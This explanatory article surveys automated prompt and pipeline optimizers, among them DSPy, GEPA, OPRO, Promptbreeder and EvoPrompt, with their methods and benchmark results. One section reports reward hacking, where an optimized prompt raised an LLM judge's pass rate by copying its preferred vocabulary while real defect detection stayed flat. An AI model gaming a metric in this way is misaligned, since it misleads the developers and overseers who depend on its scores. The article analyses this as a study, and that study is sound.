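# Automated prompt and pipeline optimizers for systems of language-model calls

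## What these optimizers tune, and the question they raise

Automated prompt and pipeline optimizers are programs that improve an application built on language models. They rewrite the text, settings or code around those models and keep the versions that score best on a chosen measure. A language model produces text in reply to a prompt, which is also text and which developers usually write by hand, through trial and error. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, liken this to setting the weights of a classifier by hand, and note that a prompt written for one model or one kind of input may not carry over to another. An optimizer automates the trial and error. OPRO, one of the simplest, searches for a better wording of a single prompt, while Meta-Harness, at the other end of the range, rewrites the program around the model.

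Many applications call a model several times, with a different prompt each time. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), which introduced an optimizer of that name, defines a compound AI system as any modular system that makes one or more language-model calls, possibly mixed with calls to outside tools, with any control flow. Such a system is also called a pipeline. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists "multi-agent system" and "language model program" among the overlapping terms.

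### A pipeline with two modules

Khattab and colleagues built a small pipeline for questions whose answers are spread across more than one document. It has two modules, each a language-model call with its own prompt, inputs and outputs. The first module writes a search query based on the question and any text collected so far, and a search engine over Wikipedia returns three passages. The pipeline runs these two steps twice, then gives all six passages to the second module, which writes the answer. Each question therefore takes three language-model calls and two searches, and a few lines of Python set their order.

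Suppose the question is about the population of an archipelago, and the first search returns a page about a single parish on one of the islands. The second query should be about the archipelago. With a weak prompt, the query module paraphrases the original question, the search returns mostly the same pages, and the answer module gets nothing useful. To fix this, a developer could change several parts of the pipeline.

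| Part | In this pipeline | A change an optimizer could make |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text that tells each module what to write | Tell the query module to look for what the passages lack |
| Demonstrations | None at first | Insert worked examples: a question, its passages, and a query that led to a right answer |
| Settings | Three passages per search; the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is; the choice of model for each module | Fetch five passages, or give query writing to a cheaper model |
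| Order of calls | Two searches, then an answer | Add a third search, or run several copies and take the majority answer |
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model, fixed by its training | Train a smaller model further on successful runs |

Hardly any tool tunes all five. DSPy is the software library that grew out of Khattab and colleagues' work. According to its selection guide, *Optimizers*, each of the library's optimizers tunes only one or two things, drawn from instructions, demonstrations and weights. Lee and colleagues sort the 26 methods in their survey by whether they are allowed to change the graph of calls, and half are. An optimizer can also choose the model. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), the optimizer proposes a prompt and a model together, following a rule to improve the prompt first and only then decide whether the current model is stronger than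 necessary, adequate or insufficient.

Text is the most convenient thing to tune because it requires no access to the model's weights, so the method also works with commercial models. Text can also be changed a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues tuned a close relative of the pipeline above that summarizes the retrieved documents between searches. The prompt for its second query module was originally one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The tuned version is about a page long. It explains that the first search has already used the original question, warns against paraphrasing it, and notes that the missing documents often concern some larger thing that the summary mentions only in passing. It also includes the archipelago case, with a query about Madeira as the example to follow. The weights of the underlying model, GPT-4.1 Mini, did not change.

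### The optimization problem

Agrawal and colleagues write a pipeline as $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$, where $M$ is the list of modules, $C$ the control flow that decides which module runs when, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ the formats of the input and output. Each module $M_i$ has a prompt $\pi_i$ and model weights $\theta_i$, along with input and output formats of its own. If the weights stay fixed, the problem is to find

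$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\text{rollouts} \le B.$$

In words: choose the prompts that give the highest expected score on the task, without running the pipeline more than $B$ times. Symbol by symbol, for the question-answering pipeline:

- $\Pi$ is the set of all the prompts, here one for the query module and one for the answer module. A prompt includes both instructions and demonstrations. $\Pi^*$ is the best such set.
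- $\Theta$ is the set of all the model weights. Agrawal and colleagues' general statement lets an optimizer choose $\Pi$ and $\Theta$ together, so that they can compare prompt tuning with reinforcement learning, which changes weights. GEPA itself holds $\Theta$ fixed, and *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) uses the narrower form given here.
- $(x, m)$ is one example. The question is $x$, and $m$ is whatever the scorer needs to judge the output, such as the correct answer (for a programming task it might be a set of tests).
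- $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution the examples come from, meaning the whole range of questions the pipeline is supposed to handle, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that range.
- $\mu$ is the metric, a function that turns an output and its $m$ into a number from 0 to 1. Exact match, a common choice, gives 1 if the output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- $B$ is the budget. A rollout is one run of the pipeline on one example, including the scoring.

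The budget limits rollouts because they take time and money, especially when the pipeline calls slow or expensive tools. When Agrawal and colleagues tuned their question-answering pipeline with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the budget was 6,871 rollouts.

In this formula, $\mu$ scores only the final output. Khattab and colleagues count this as an advantage because a list of questions and answers is enough, and nobody has to write example search queries for the query module. It also creates the main technical difficulty of tuning a pipeline. A score of 0 means the answer was wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether the query module searched for the wrong thing or the answer module misread a good passage. The tools differ a great deal in how they attribute errors to modules.

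The metric defines what counts as success. Exact match, a simple metric, gives the pipeline full marks for a correct answer that the model learned in training, even if both searches failed. Khattab and colleagues show a stricter metric that also requires the answer to appear word for word in one of the retrieved passages. Which metric is better depends on whether the developer cares where the answer came from.

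### Training, validation and test data

No optimizer can compute the expectation in the formula, because $\mathcal{T}$ includes questions that nobody has asked yet. Optimizers work from a finite list instead, and Lee and colleagues write the objective as the average of the metric over $N$ training examples. A prompt can raise that average just by suiting those particular examples, so researchers split the data to catch this. For HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several Wikipedia documents, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 examples for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The optimizer has full access to the training examples, including their text and answers. It gets only scores from the validation examples and uses them to choose between candidate prompts. The researchers use the test examples, which are held-out data, only to check the result.

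DSPy's documentation recommends using 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation, often the reverse of the practice with neural networks. It also advises collecting at least 300 examples, though 30 can already help. The split probably favors validation because an optimizer needs only a few informative failures to propose a rewrite, but many scored runs to tell whether the new prompt is better or just scored well by chance. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which fits this explanation. Counting only training rollouts, it needed between 79 and 737 to reach its best performance.

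Validation scores have a weakness too, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that prompt is. In one run in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the optimizer chose a prompt it had never validated over the one with the best validation score, and the unvalidated prompt did better on the test set, 52.0% against 49.3%. The paper takes this as evidence that an accumulated understanding of the task can be a better guide than validation scores. But the test set has only 150 examples, so the gap is four questions, which is too small to be strong evidence.

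Test sets also differ in how demanding they are. One drawn from the same source as the training data checks only whether the prompt works on new examples of a familiar kind. Agrawal and colleagues used IFBench, a benchmark of instructions with precise constraints on the output, such as mentioning a word at least three times, and tested on 58 constraints that were new to the optimizer. For competition mathematics, they tuned on 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME exams and tested on the 30 problems from 2025.

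### The loop: propose, run, score, keep

The tools share a basic loop. One turn of it, for the query module, might go as follows.

1. Propose: a language model inside the optimizer, the proposer, receives the module's current instructions and some failed runs, and writes a revised version that tells the module to search for the larger place a passage mentions.
2. Run: the pipeline answers a batch of questions under the revised instructions. The model that does this work is the executor.
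3. Score: the metric gives each answer a number.
4. Keep: if the average has risen, the revised instructions join or replace the old ones, and otherwise the optimizer drops them.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a nearly minimal version of the loop. The optimizer ran a base prompt on half of the examples, sent the wrong answers to the proposer, and asked it to revise the prompt without changing the task or output format. It chose among the revisions by their scores on the other half and stopped after at most three rounds. GPT-4o-mini was both proposer and executor.

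As that case shows, proposer and executor are roles, and one model can fill both. DSPy's MIPROv2 optimizer has a separate slot for each, and according to the guide, the proposer is often the stronger model. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, the proposer is a full agent that works out what kinds of mistake the executor makes and keeps notes on which edits helped. *SePO* (2026) notes that optimizers usually tune the executor's prompt but leave the proposer's human-written prompt fixed. SePO makes that prompt tunable as well. Whichever models fill the roles, the request to improve the results goes to the proposer. The executor gets only the resulting prompt, which may or may not mention how its work will be scored.

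The optimizers implement this loop differently. MIPROv2 uses only the metric's numeric score, whereas GEPA also gives the proposer written comments on what went wrong. DSPy's BootstrapFewShot has no proposer. It runs the pipeline on training questions, keeps the records of the runs that pass the metric, and inserts them into the prompts as demonstrations. According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, but according to the selection guide, a GEPA or MIPROv2 run can cost hundreds of dollars.

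The optimizer produces a plain-text file that anyone can read. The developer loads this file and runs the pipeline with the optimizer switched off, which makes it a frozen pipeline. This is offline tuning, unlike inference-time optimization, in which a system such as AlphaEvolve keeps searching against a scorer while it solves the actual problem.

### Selected for a score, or seeking it

Every turn of the loop favours a higher score, but the finished pipeline may not itself be trying to score well. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't look for anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish the purpose a system was optimized for from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. The forum post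 *Optimisation* draws the distinction in terms of behaviour, which may be selected for achieving an outcome, guided by predictions about how to achieve it, or, as is common, a mixture of the two.

Selection alone can produce behaviour that looks cunning. Khattab and colleagues tuned a one-module program on school mathematics problems. The program asked for an answer directly, with no separate field for reasoning. They found that the tuned prompts let the model reason inside the answer field, which the metric permitted because it checked only the final number. The tuning procedure did not need to represent this gap in the metric. It kept the attempts that gave the right answer, and those that reasoned first were presumably right more often.

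The gap did no harm in that case, since reasoning first is a good way to do arithmetic. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong optimization. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cites a production system in which a language model judged the explanations accompanying defect reports. One change to the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Held-out examples would not have exposed this if the same judge had scored them. Wahi also notes that an optimizer can exploit a flaw without representing it, because keeping the high-scoring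 candidates can be enough. So even blatant reward hacking does not establish that the tuned system wants a high score.

For that, the system would need some goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system chooses its behaviour because of its effect on an outcome, and adapts when circumstances change. The optimizer has some with respect to the metric, because it compares candidates by their scores. If the developer replaces exact match with a metric that rewards long answers, the optimizer will start to favour different prompts. The frozen pipeline no longer contains the metric, so after the same change its prompts would still contain instructions to give short answers. But the pipeline's modules are language models, which can follow an instruction to satisfy a grader and work out what would satisfy it on a new question. A pipeline's score can't show whether tuning has turned it into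 a system that does this or has only given it better instructions for the task.

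## How OPRO uses a language model to search for prompts

The first automatic searches for prompts did not use a language model to suggest the wording. AutoPrompt (2020) searched over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It chose replacements using gradients, which are computed inside the model and show how a small change to the input would change the output. RLPrompt (2022) used reinforcement learning, rewarding a program when the token sequences it produced scored well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, point out that such methods don't work when a developer can reach the model only through an API that takes in text and returns text. The prompts could also be fragile. In preliminary tests for *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), RLPrompt's short strings of tokens scored zero or close to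 it on every task when they replaced the whole prompt.

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, uses a language model to write prompts. It works through an API, and the prompts it finds are ordinary sentences. The model proposes a set of instructions, and APE measures the accuracy of each one and keeps the best. The model then rewrites each of these in other words while keeping its meaning. It receives one instruction at a time, without a score, and APE uses accuracy only to decide which versions to keep.

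### One step of OPRO

In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the language model that proposes new instructions receives the scores of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to tune one instruction for one language-model call.

1. OPRO assembles a meta-prompt, the text it sends to the proposer. This contains up to 20 of the best instructions so far, each with its training accuracy rounded to a whole number. It also contains three examples of the task, with a marker where the instruction will go, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.
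2. The old instructions run from the lowest score to the highest, so the best one comes last.
3. OPRO sends the same meta-prompt eight times. The temperature is 1.0, high enough for the eight replies to differ.
4. The executor answers a fixed sample of training questions under each new instruction, and OPRO records the percentage it gets right.
5. The new instructions join the list, and only the top 20 go into the next meta-prompt.

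The search stops when the proposer stops finding better instructions or after a maximum number of steps, normally 200. On the mathematics benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, the fixed sample was 3.5% of 7,473 training problems, or about 260. A full run could therefore score 1,600 instructions and need more than 400,000 rollouts, about 60 times GEPA's budget for question answering.

Here is an invented round for arithmetic word problems. The list holds only three instructions, and the model samples three new ones instead of eight.

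| Instruction | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old: "Answer the question." | 52 | Dropped |
| Old: "Solve the problem with care." | 58 | Dropped |
| Old: "List the quantities, then solve." | 66 | Kept |
| New: "List the quantities with their units, then solve." | 71 | Kept |
| New: "Write down each quantity before solving." | 61 | Kept |
| New: "Solve with great care." | 55 | Dropped |

The next meta-prompt will list the three survivors in the order 61, 66, 71, and all of them are about listing quantities. The proposer may have inferred from the three old scores that listing quantities helped, and built on that. Or it may have just reworded the old instructions, and the selection step discarded the rewordings that did badly. The list would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a rising accuracy curve which happened.

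In the real runs, the jump in accuracy often came several steps after a much better instruction appeared. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the makeup of the list. The proposer writes instructions similar to the good one, and these gradually replace the weaker entries. Once only strong entries are left, all eight new samples improve together.

### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested OPRO with PaLM 2-L and text-bison from Google and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, all now several generations old. They began with numerical problems, including linear regression, where the proposer had to find the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of a line through 50 noisy data points. The meta-prompt listed earlier guesses with their errors but left out the formula, since a model could often have calculated the answer from it. When the true values were 15 and 14, within the range of the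 starting guesses, GPT-4 found the best pair after an average of 4.0 steps and 17.2 different guesses. When they were 36 and −1, far outside that range, it needed an average of 50.4 steps and 116.4 different guesses.

GPT-4 was the best of the three models tested at continuing a trend. If the error fell as $b$ went from 7 to 6 to 5 with $w$ fixed at 8, GPT-4 was the most likely to try $b = 4$ next. It was using scores to find a direction, though on a very simple problem. On the Rosenbrock function, which has its minimum in a narrow curved valley, the search often got stuck near (0, 0) when the minimum was at (20, 400). The models also gave wrong function values and repeated old guesses after saying they would try a new one. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates these failures into a poor grasp of the problem's structure and mistakes in carrying out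 the search.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. With 10 cities, all three models found the best route on all five test problems. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11.0% longer than the best known routes, which came from a specialized solver. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were 133.0% longer and text-bison's were 219.8% longer. Farthest insertion, a simple rule that builds a route one city at a time, produced routes that were 9.8% longer.

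OPRO was mainly used to optimize prompts. The results below are for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The executor, the model that answered the problems, was PaLM 2-L without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. OPRO put each prompt at the beginning of the executor's answer, and the executor continued from there.

| Opening text | Origin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
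| (none) | | 34.0% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | OPRO's starting point | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Written by hand | 71.8% |
| "Let's do the math!" | OPRO, within the first six steps | 76.3% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO, step 107 | 80.2% |

APE's best-known instruction, a longer version of the step-by-step line, scored 58.8% with this executor. OPRO's gain over the hand-written line is large but probably somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose which instruction to report for each pair of models by its test accuracy. With text-bison as executor, the best OPRO instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for APE's and 64.4% for "Let's think step by step." The best instruction that GPT-4 proposed for text-bison scored only 62.7%. None of the winning GSM8K instructions mentions a score, although the meta-prompt included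 a request for a high one.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, OPRO tuned instructions on 20% of the examples and tested them on the rest. Its instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, so some of the apparent improvement during tuning was overfitting. The instructions still worked on related data. The "deep breath" line, tuned on GSM8K, scored 95.3% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.7% for "Let's think step by step".

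Small changes in wording had large and odd effects. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. This makes it hard for a proposer to learn from the scores which phrases help. A proposer that combined phrases from the first two prompts would have done worse than by keeping either one.

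Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the meta-prompt one at a time, on GSM8K and a task about sports. Listing the instructions from worst to best gave faster progress and better final accuracy than the reverse or a random order. They suggest this is because a model's output tends to resemble the text near the end of its prompt. Showing the accuracies led to better instructions than hiding them. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5 the proposer often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, while at 1.5 and above it more often ignored the list.

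Another test removed the iteration by having the proposer write 50 instructions at once, based only on the starting instruction, its accuracy and the task examples. On GSM8K, none of the 50 had higher training accuracy than the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem". The normal procedure had found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after trying about as many instructions.

### Does the proposer use the scores?

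APE can improve over many rounds too, since it also keeps the best of what it tries. To separate the contributions of the proposer and the selection step, write $p$ for the current prompt, $H$ for the list of earlier prompts with their scores, and $\pi$ for the probability distribution from which the proposer draws a new prompt. A distinction from Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, then gives two ways to propose:

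$$p_{\text{new}} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid \text{task}, p, H) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_{\text{new}} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid \text{task}, p).$$

The proposer can use $H$ to find changes that tend to raise the scores. Without $H$, it relies on what it learned about good prompts in training, and the scores are used only to select among its proposals. If OPRO works because the proposer is given the scores, proposals made with $H$ should score higher than those made without it when both methods test the same number of prompts.

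OPRO's own experiments are only partial evidence for this. Yang and colleagues tried hiding the accuracies and, separately, shuffling the instructions, but each test left some information about quality, because the instructions were still sorted from worst to best in the first and still showed their accuracies in the second. The test that generated 50 instructions at once removed both the history and the iteration, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the history either. The better comparison is with APE repeated over several rounds.

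In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared OPRO with repeated APE, which sees neither scores nor errors, on four BIG-Bench tasks. GPT-4 proposed the prompts. Both methods used the same kind of starting prompts and the same search procedure, which kept the five best prompts in each of ten rounds. Repeated APE generally did better than OPRO. One reason Ma and colleagues offer is that APE stays close to a prompt that already works, whereas OPRO can write something quite different. But OPRO normally runs for up to 200 rounds, so the result may not hold for longer searches.

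A larger comparison, in *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026), found OPRO and history-free sampling about equal. It tested both on ten tasks, with 30 scored prompts per run and 30 repetitions. The proposer was Llama 3.3 70B and the executor was Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which was near the strongest models of 2026. OPRO won 40% of the runs, lost 34% and tied 26%. Access to the scores helped little here, at least over 30 prompts.

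The scores did contain useful information, though, and Lin and colleagues' own optimizer, ReElicit, uses a statistical model to extract it. A language model first describes each prompt with a few numerical features, such as how much it controls the answer's format. A Gaussian process then predicts the scores of untried feature combinations, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and chooses promising combinations. The language model writes prompts to fit them. ReElicit matched or beat OPRO in 79% of runs. Its extra calls to the language model could account for some of the advantage, but replacing the Gaussian process's choices with random ones caused one of the clearest drops in performance. This suggests that part of the advantage came from the scores, and that OPRO's proposer made less effective use of the same kind of scores.

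*Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) contains a similar result for the narrower decision of which prompt-writing technique, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, to apply next. An algorithm that learned each technique's effectiveness from the scores beat random choice by about 1.7% on average. Letting the language model decide was worse than random choice.

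Current models make some use of scores. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 50 attempts to minimize unknown numerical functions. The models saw only their earlier guesses, the results and the permitted range. In a separate test that began with ten random points, each model's next guess was close to the best point so far, not the most recent one, so the models were using the scores to choose where to search.

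That strategy worked on functions with many good low points. Averaged over the three models, the language model beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 such problems. CMA-ES is a classical optimizer that moves and reshapes a cloud of candidate points as results come in. On 100 problems based on physical systems, where the best point is isolated, the language model won on only 40. It also lost on 35 of 48 benchmark problems with five variables. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which try uncertain regions, didn't stop them from staying near the best point found so far.

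Staying near the best candidate may suit prompts well. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 older models on eight tasks, two of which were prompt optimization. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed their search. The rate of improvements was the strongest predictor of the final result, though a run with more improvements will usually finish higher anyway. The novelty of the models' proposals did not predict the final result. This finding is more informative, because it counts against the idea that a good proposer succeeds by trying very different things.

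Most of the change seems to come from what the model already knows. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), language models tuned the settings of other machine-learning programs, and the first round brought most of the total improvement on every task, even though later rounds had more scores to work with. On one problem, all the language-model searches settled on conventional settings and missed an unusual combination that CMA-ES found. The paper tested settings rather than prompts, but the result fits the prompt experiments. The proposer most likely uses scores mainly to identify a good prompt to imitate, and draws the new wording from its training.

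If so, hiding the scores from the proposer should do little harm as long as selection is good. Fu and colleagues tested this on programs with an optimizer called HERO. HERO gives the proposer the task and the current program but no scores, and the proposer suggests several separate edits. HERO then tests combinations of the edits and keeps the best combination, so one harmful edit doesn't cause the useful ones to be rejected. On a problem about fitting 26 circles into a square, HERO reached a target score in fewer steps than optimizers that show scores to the model. However, one HERO step can require scoring many combinations, so fewer steps may not mean fewer evaluations. Fu and colleagues do not claim that scores are useless to a proposer, and HERO's better selection could explain much of its lead.

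Because OPRO relies on the proposer's knowledge, the proposer's quality also matters. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested the method on GSM8K with the same model as proposer and executor. With Gemini-Pro, OPRO reached 76.9%, against 71.3% for the hand-written prompt "Let's think step by step." With Llama-2-70B, it reached only 28.0%, against 39.4% for the hand-written prompt. OPRO also did worse than that prompt with Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B, but with Llama-2-7B it raised accuracy from 24.3% to 29.8%. For Llama-2-13B, final accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% depending on how the request in the meta-prompt was worded, so OPRO still needed a person to write a good meta-prompt. Because one model filled both roles, these results don't fully show whether the proposer was weak or the executor responded badly to instructions.

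Yang and colleagues got similar results whether they put wrongly answered examples or random ones in the meta-prompt. Ma and colleagues studied optimizers that ask the model to explain the executor's mistakes before rewriting the prompt. When they replaced the real mistakes with fake ones, made by flipping the executor's answers, final accuracy was about the same on three of four tasks and slightly lower on the fourth. From the second round on, more than half of the explanations repeated a point already made about the same prompt. GPT-4's explanations appeared to be guesses based on its general knowledge of the task.

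Some of those guesses were still useful. Ma and colleagues used APE to reword prompts from the first two rounds of this error-based rewriting, and the results were better on most tasks than with APE alone. The error-based rewriting had added useful content that rewording alone had not found, but had worded it poorly.

A newer proposer does seem to respond to which failures it sees. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to revise prompts from batches of three examples, with written feedback on each. It replaced at most one example in each batch with one chosen to expose a known weakness of the current prompt, which raised the average final validation score on six benchmarks with the same rollout budget. If GPT-5.1 had only been producing plausible rewordings, changing one example should have made no difference. However, the study compared two selections of real examples, so it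 did not repeat the test with fake errors, and its proposer read written feedback, which OPRO does not provide.

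## How Promptbreeder evolves prompts and its own mutation instructions

A person writes the prompt that OPRO uses to request better prompts, and it stays the same for the whole run, although its wording can change the results a great deal. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes an optimizer from Google DeepMind that rewrites such requests along with the task prompts. Promptbreeder is an evolutionary algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worse ones. Fernando and colleagues chose this method because APE's gains had levelled off after about three rounds, and they expected a more varied population to keep improving.

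### Units and tournaments

The population usually has 50 units. Each unit contains two task prompts and one mutation prompt, which is an instruction for the proposer on how to rewrite the task prompts. The executor receives the first task prompt with the question and generates its working, then receives that working with the second task prompt and generates the final answer. A unit can also contain two or three of the executor's own correct solutions as demonstrations. PaLM 2-L was both proposer and executor.

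The user supplies only a short problem description, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." To create a first task prompt, Promptbreeder combines this description with a random mutation prompt from a list of 56 and a random "thinking style" from a list of 39, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The model then writes a variant of the description, which serves as the task prompt.

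A unit's fitness is its accuracy on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. In a binary tournament, Promptbreeder picks two units and replaces the less fit one with a mutated copy of the other. Every unit enters one tournament per generation, so half the population is replaced. A run takes 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations, or 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts.

The winner stays in the population, so a bad mutation does not destroy a good prompt. But the scores are noisy. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a slightly worse prompt will often win. Selection uses only the overall score, so a unit gets no extra credit for solving questions that no other unit solves, whereas GEPA's Pareto selection would give it credit.

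### The mutation operators

Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in five classes. Promptbreeder picks one at random for each new copy, with equal probability.

| Class | What the proposer receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The mutation prompt and the old task prompt, or just the problem description and the words "A list of 100 hints" | Task prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | A list of the population's task prompts, or of earlier winners in the unit's ancestry, to continue | Task prompt |
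| Hypermutation | The old mutation prompt and a request to improve it, or the problem description and a thinking style | Mutation prompt, then task prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | Correct solutions, with a request for the instruction that produced them | Task prompt |
| Crossover and context shuffling | Nothing, since ordinary code does the swapping | Task prompt from another unit, or demonstrations |

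The lists in the second class leave out the fitness values because, in preliminary tests, the model did not seem to understand them and copied existing entries. One operator sorts the list from worst to best but tells the model that it runs from best to worst. Fernando and colleagues found that this false description made the new prompts more varied, because the model otherwise stayed too close to the last entry.

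Direct mutation and hypermutation have the same form. If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ a mutation prompt and $H$ the hypermutation prompt, then

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M),$$

where $+$ joins two pieces of text. $H$ is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Promptbreeder applies $M'$ to the unit's task prompt immediately, so the next fitness score reflects the new mutation prompt too. A mutation prompt has no score of its own. It spreads when the task prompts it produces win tournaments, because their copies inherit it.

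### One unit through a generation

The conference version of *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a small population. Here are two of its units, each shown with one task prompt for simplicity.

| Unit | Task prompt | Mutation prompt | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Draw a diagram representing the math problem" | "Mutate the prompt with an unexpected twist" | 0.4 |
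| B | "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever" | "Change this instruction to make it more fun" | 0.2 |

The rest of this example is invented.

1. Promptbreeder draws A and B for a tournament, and A wins.
2. It copies A and happens to choose the form of hypermutation that revises the existing mutation prompt.
3. The proposer receives $H$ and A's mutation prompt, and writes a new mutation prompt: "Add one surprising but useful step to the prompt."
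4. The proposer receives this new mutation prompt and A's task prompt, and writes: "Draw a diagram, then use it to check your answer."
5. The new task prompt and mutation prompt replace B. Unit A stays as it was.
6. In the next generation, the new unit answers 100 questions. If it scores 0.5, it will beat A and any other unit below that score, and its copies will start out with both new prompts.

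If Promptbreeder had used direct mutation in step 2, it would have rewritten the task prompt with A's old mutation prompt, and the copy would have kept that mutation prompt.

### Results from 2023

Fernando and colleagues compared Promptbreeder with other prompts on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of commonsense questions, using PaLM 2-L throughout. Plan-and-Solve is a hand-written prompt that asks the model to make a plan first. The table gives the better of its two versions. All figures are test accuracy in percent.

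| Test | Plan-and-Solve | APE | Promptbreeder | Promptbreeder with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 82.2 | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| AddSub | 74.4 | 72.2 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| SVAMP | 86.3 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| GSM8K | 60.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| AQuA-RAT | 40.2 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA | 50.1 | 38.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 67.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |

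The comparison favours Promptbreeder because it tuned prompts for each test separately. The APE column uses a single prompt that APE had produced for MultiArith and GSM8K, so the table doesn't show that Promptbreeder's search is better than APE's. OPRO's "deep breath" prompt, which scored 80.2%, is a fairer comparison because OPRO had also tuned it on GSM8K.

Some of the winning prompts are strange. The best one for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. The problem description for CommonsenseQA wrongly called the questions math word problems, and the best evolved prompts repeated the mistake. When units contained demonstrations, the task prompts often became nonsensical. One AddSub unit had the prompts "The mutant" and "mutant". Fernando and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mattered more than the prompts in such cases.

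The prompts evolved for detecting hate speech were much more sensible. A pair of long prompts defined hate speech and told the model to identify the target group, look for threatening or abusive language, and consider the context. The pair scored 89% on the ETHOS dataset, compared with 80% for "Determine whether a text contains hate speech".

### EvoPrompt's fixed operators

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also evolves a population of prompts, but it uses fixed mutation instructions written by people. It starts from a mixture of human-written and generated prompts and comes in two versions.

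The genetic version of EvoPrompt chooses two parent prompts with probabilities proportional to their scores. The proposer combines them and alters the result. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, EvoPrompt keeps the best half of the old and new prompts combined.

The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for numerical problems that makes a new candidate from three others, $y = a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ sets the step size. In the text version, the proposer finds where two random prompts differ, rewrites those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. It then mixes the result with an existing prompt, and the new prompt replaces the existing one only if it scores higher. Guo and colleagues left the shared parts unchanged because wording that two surviving prompts share is probably useful.

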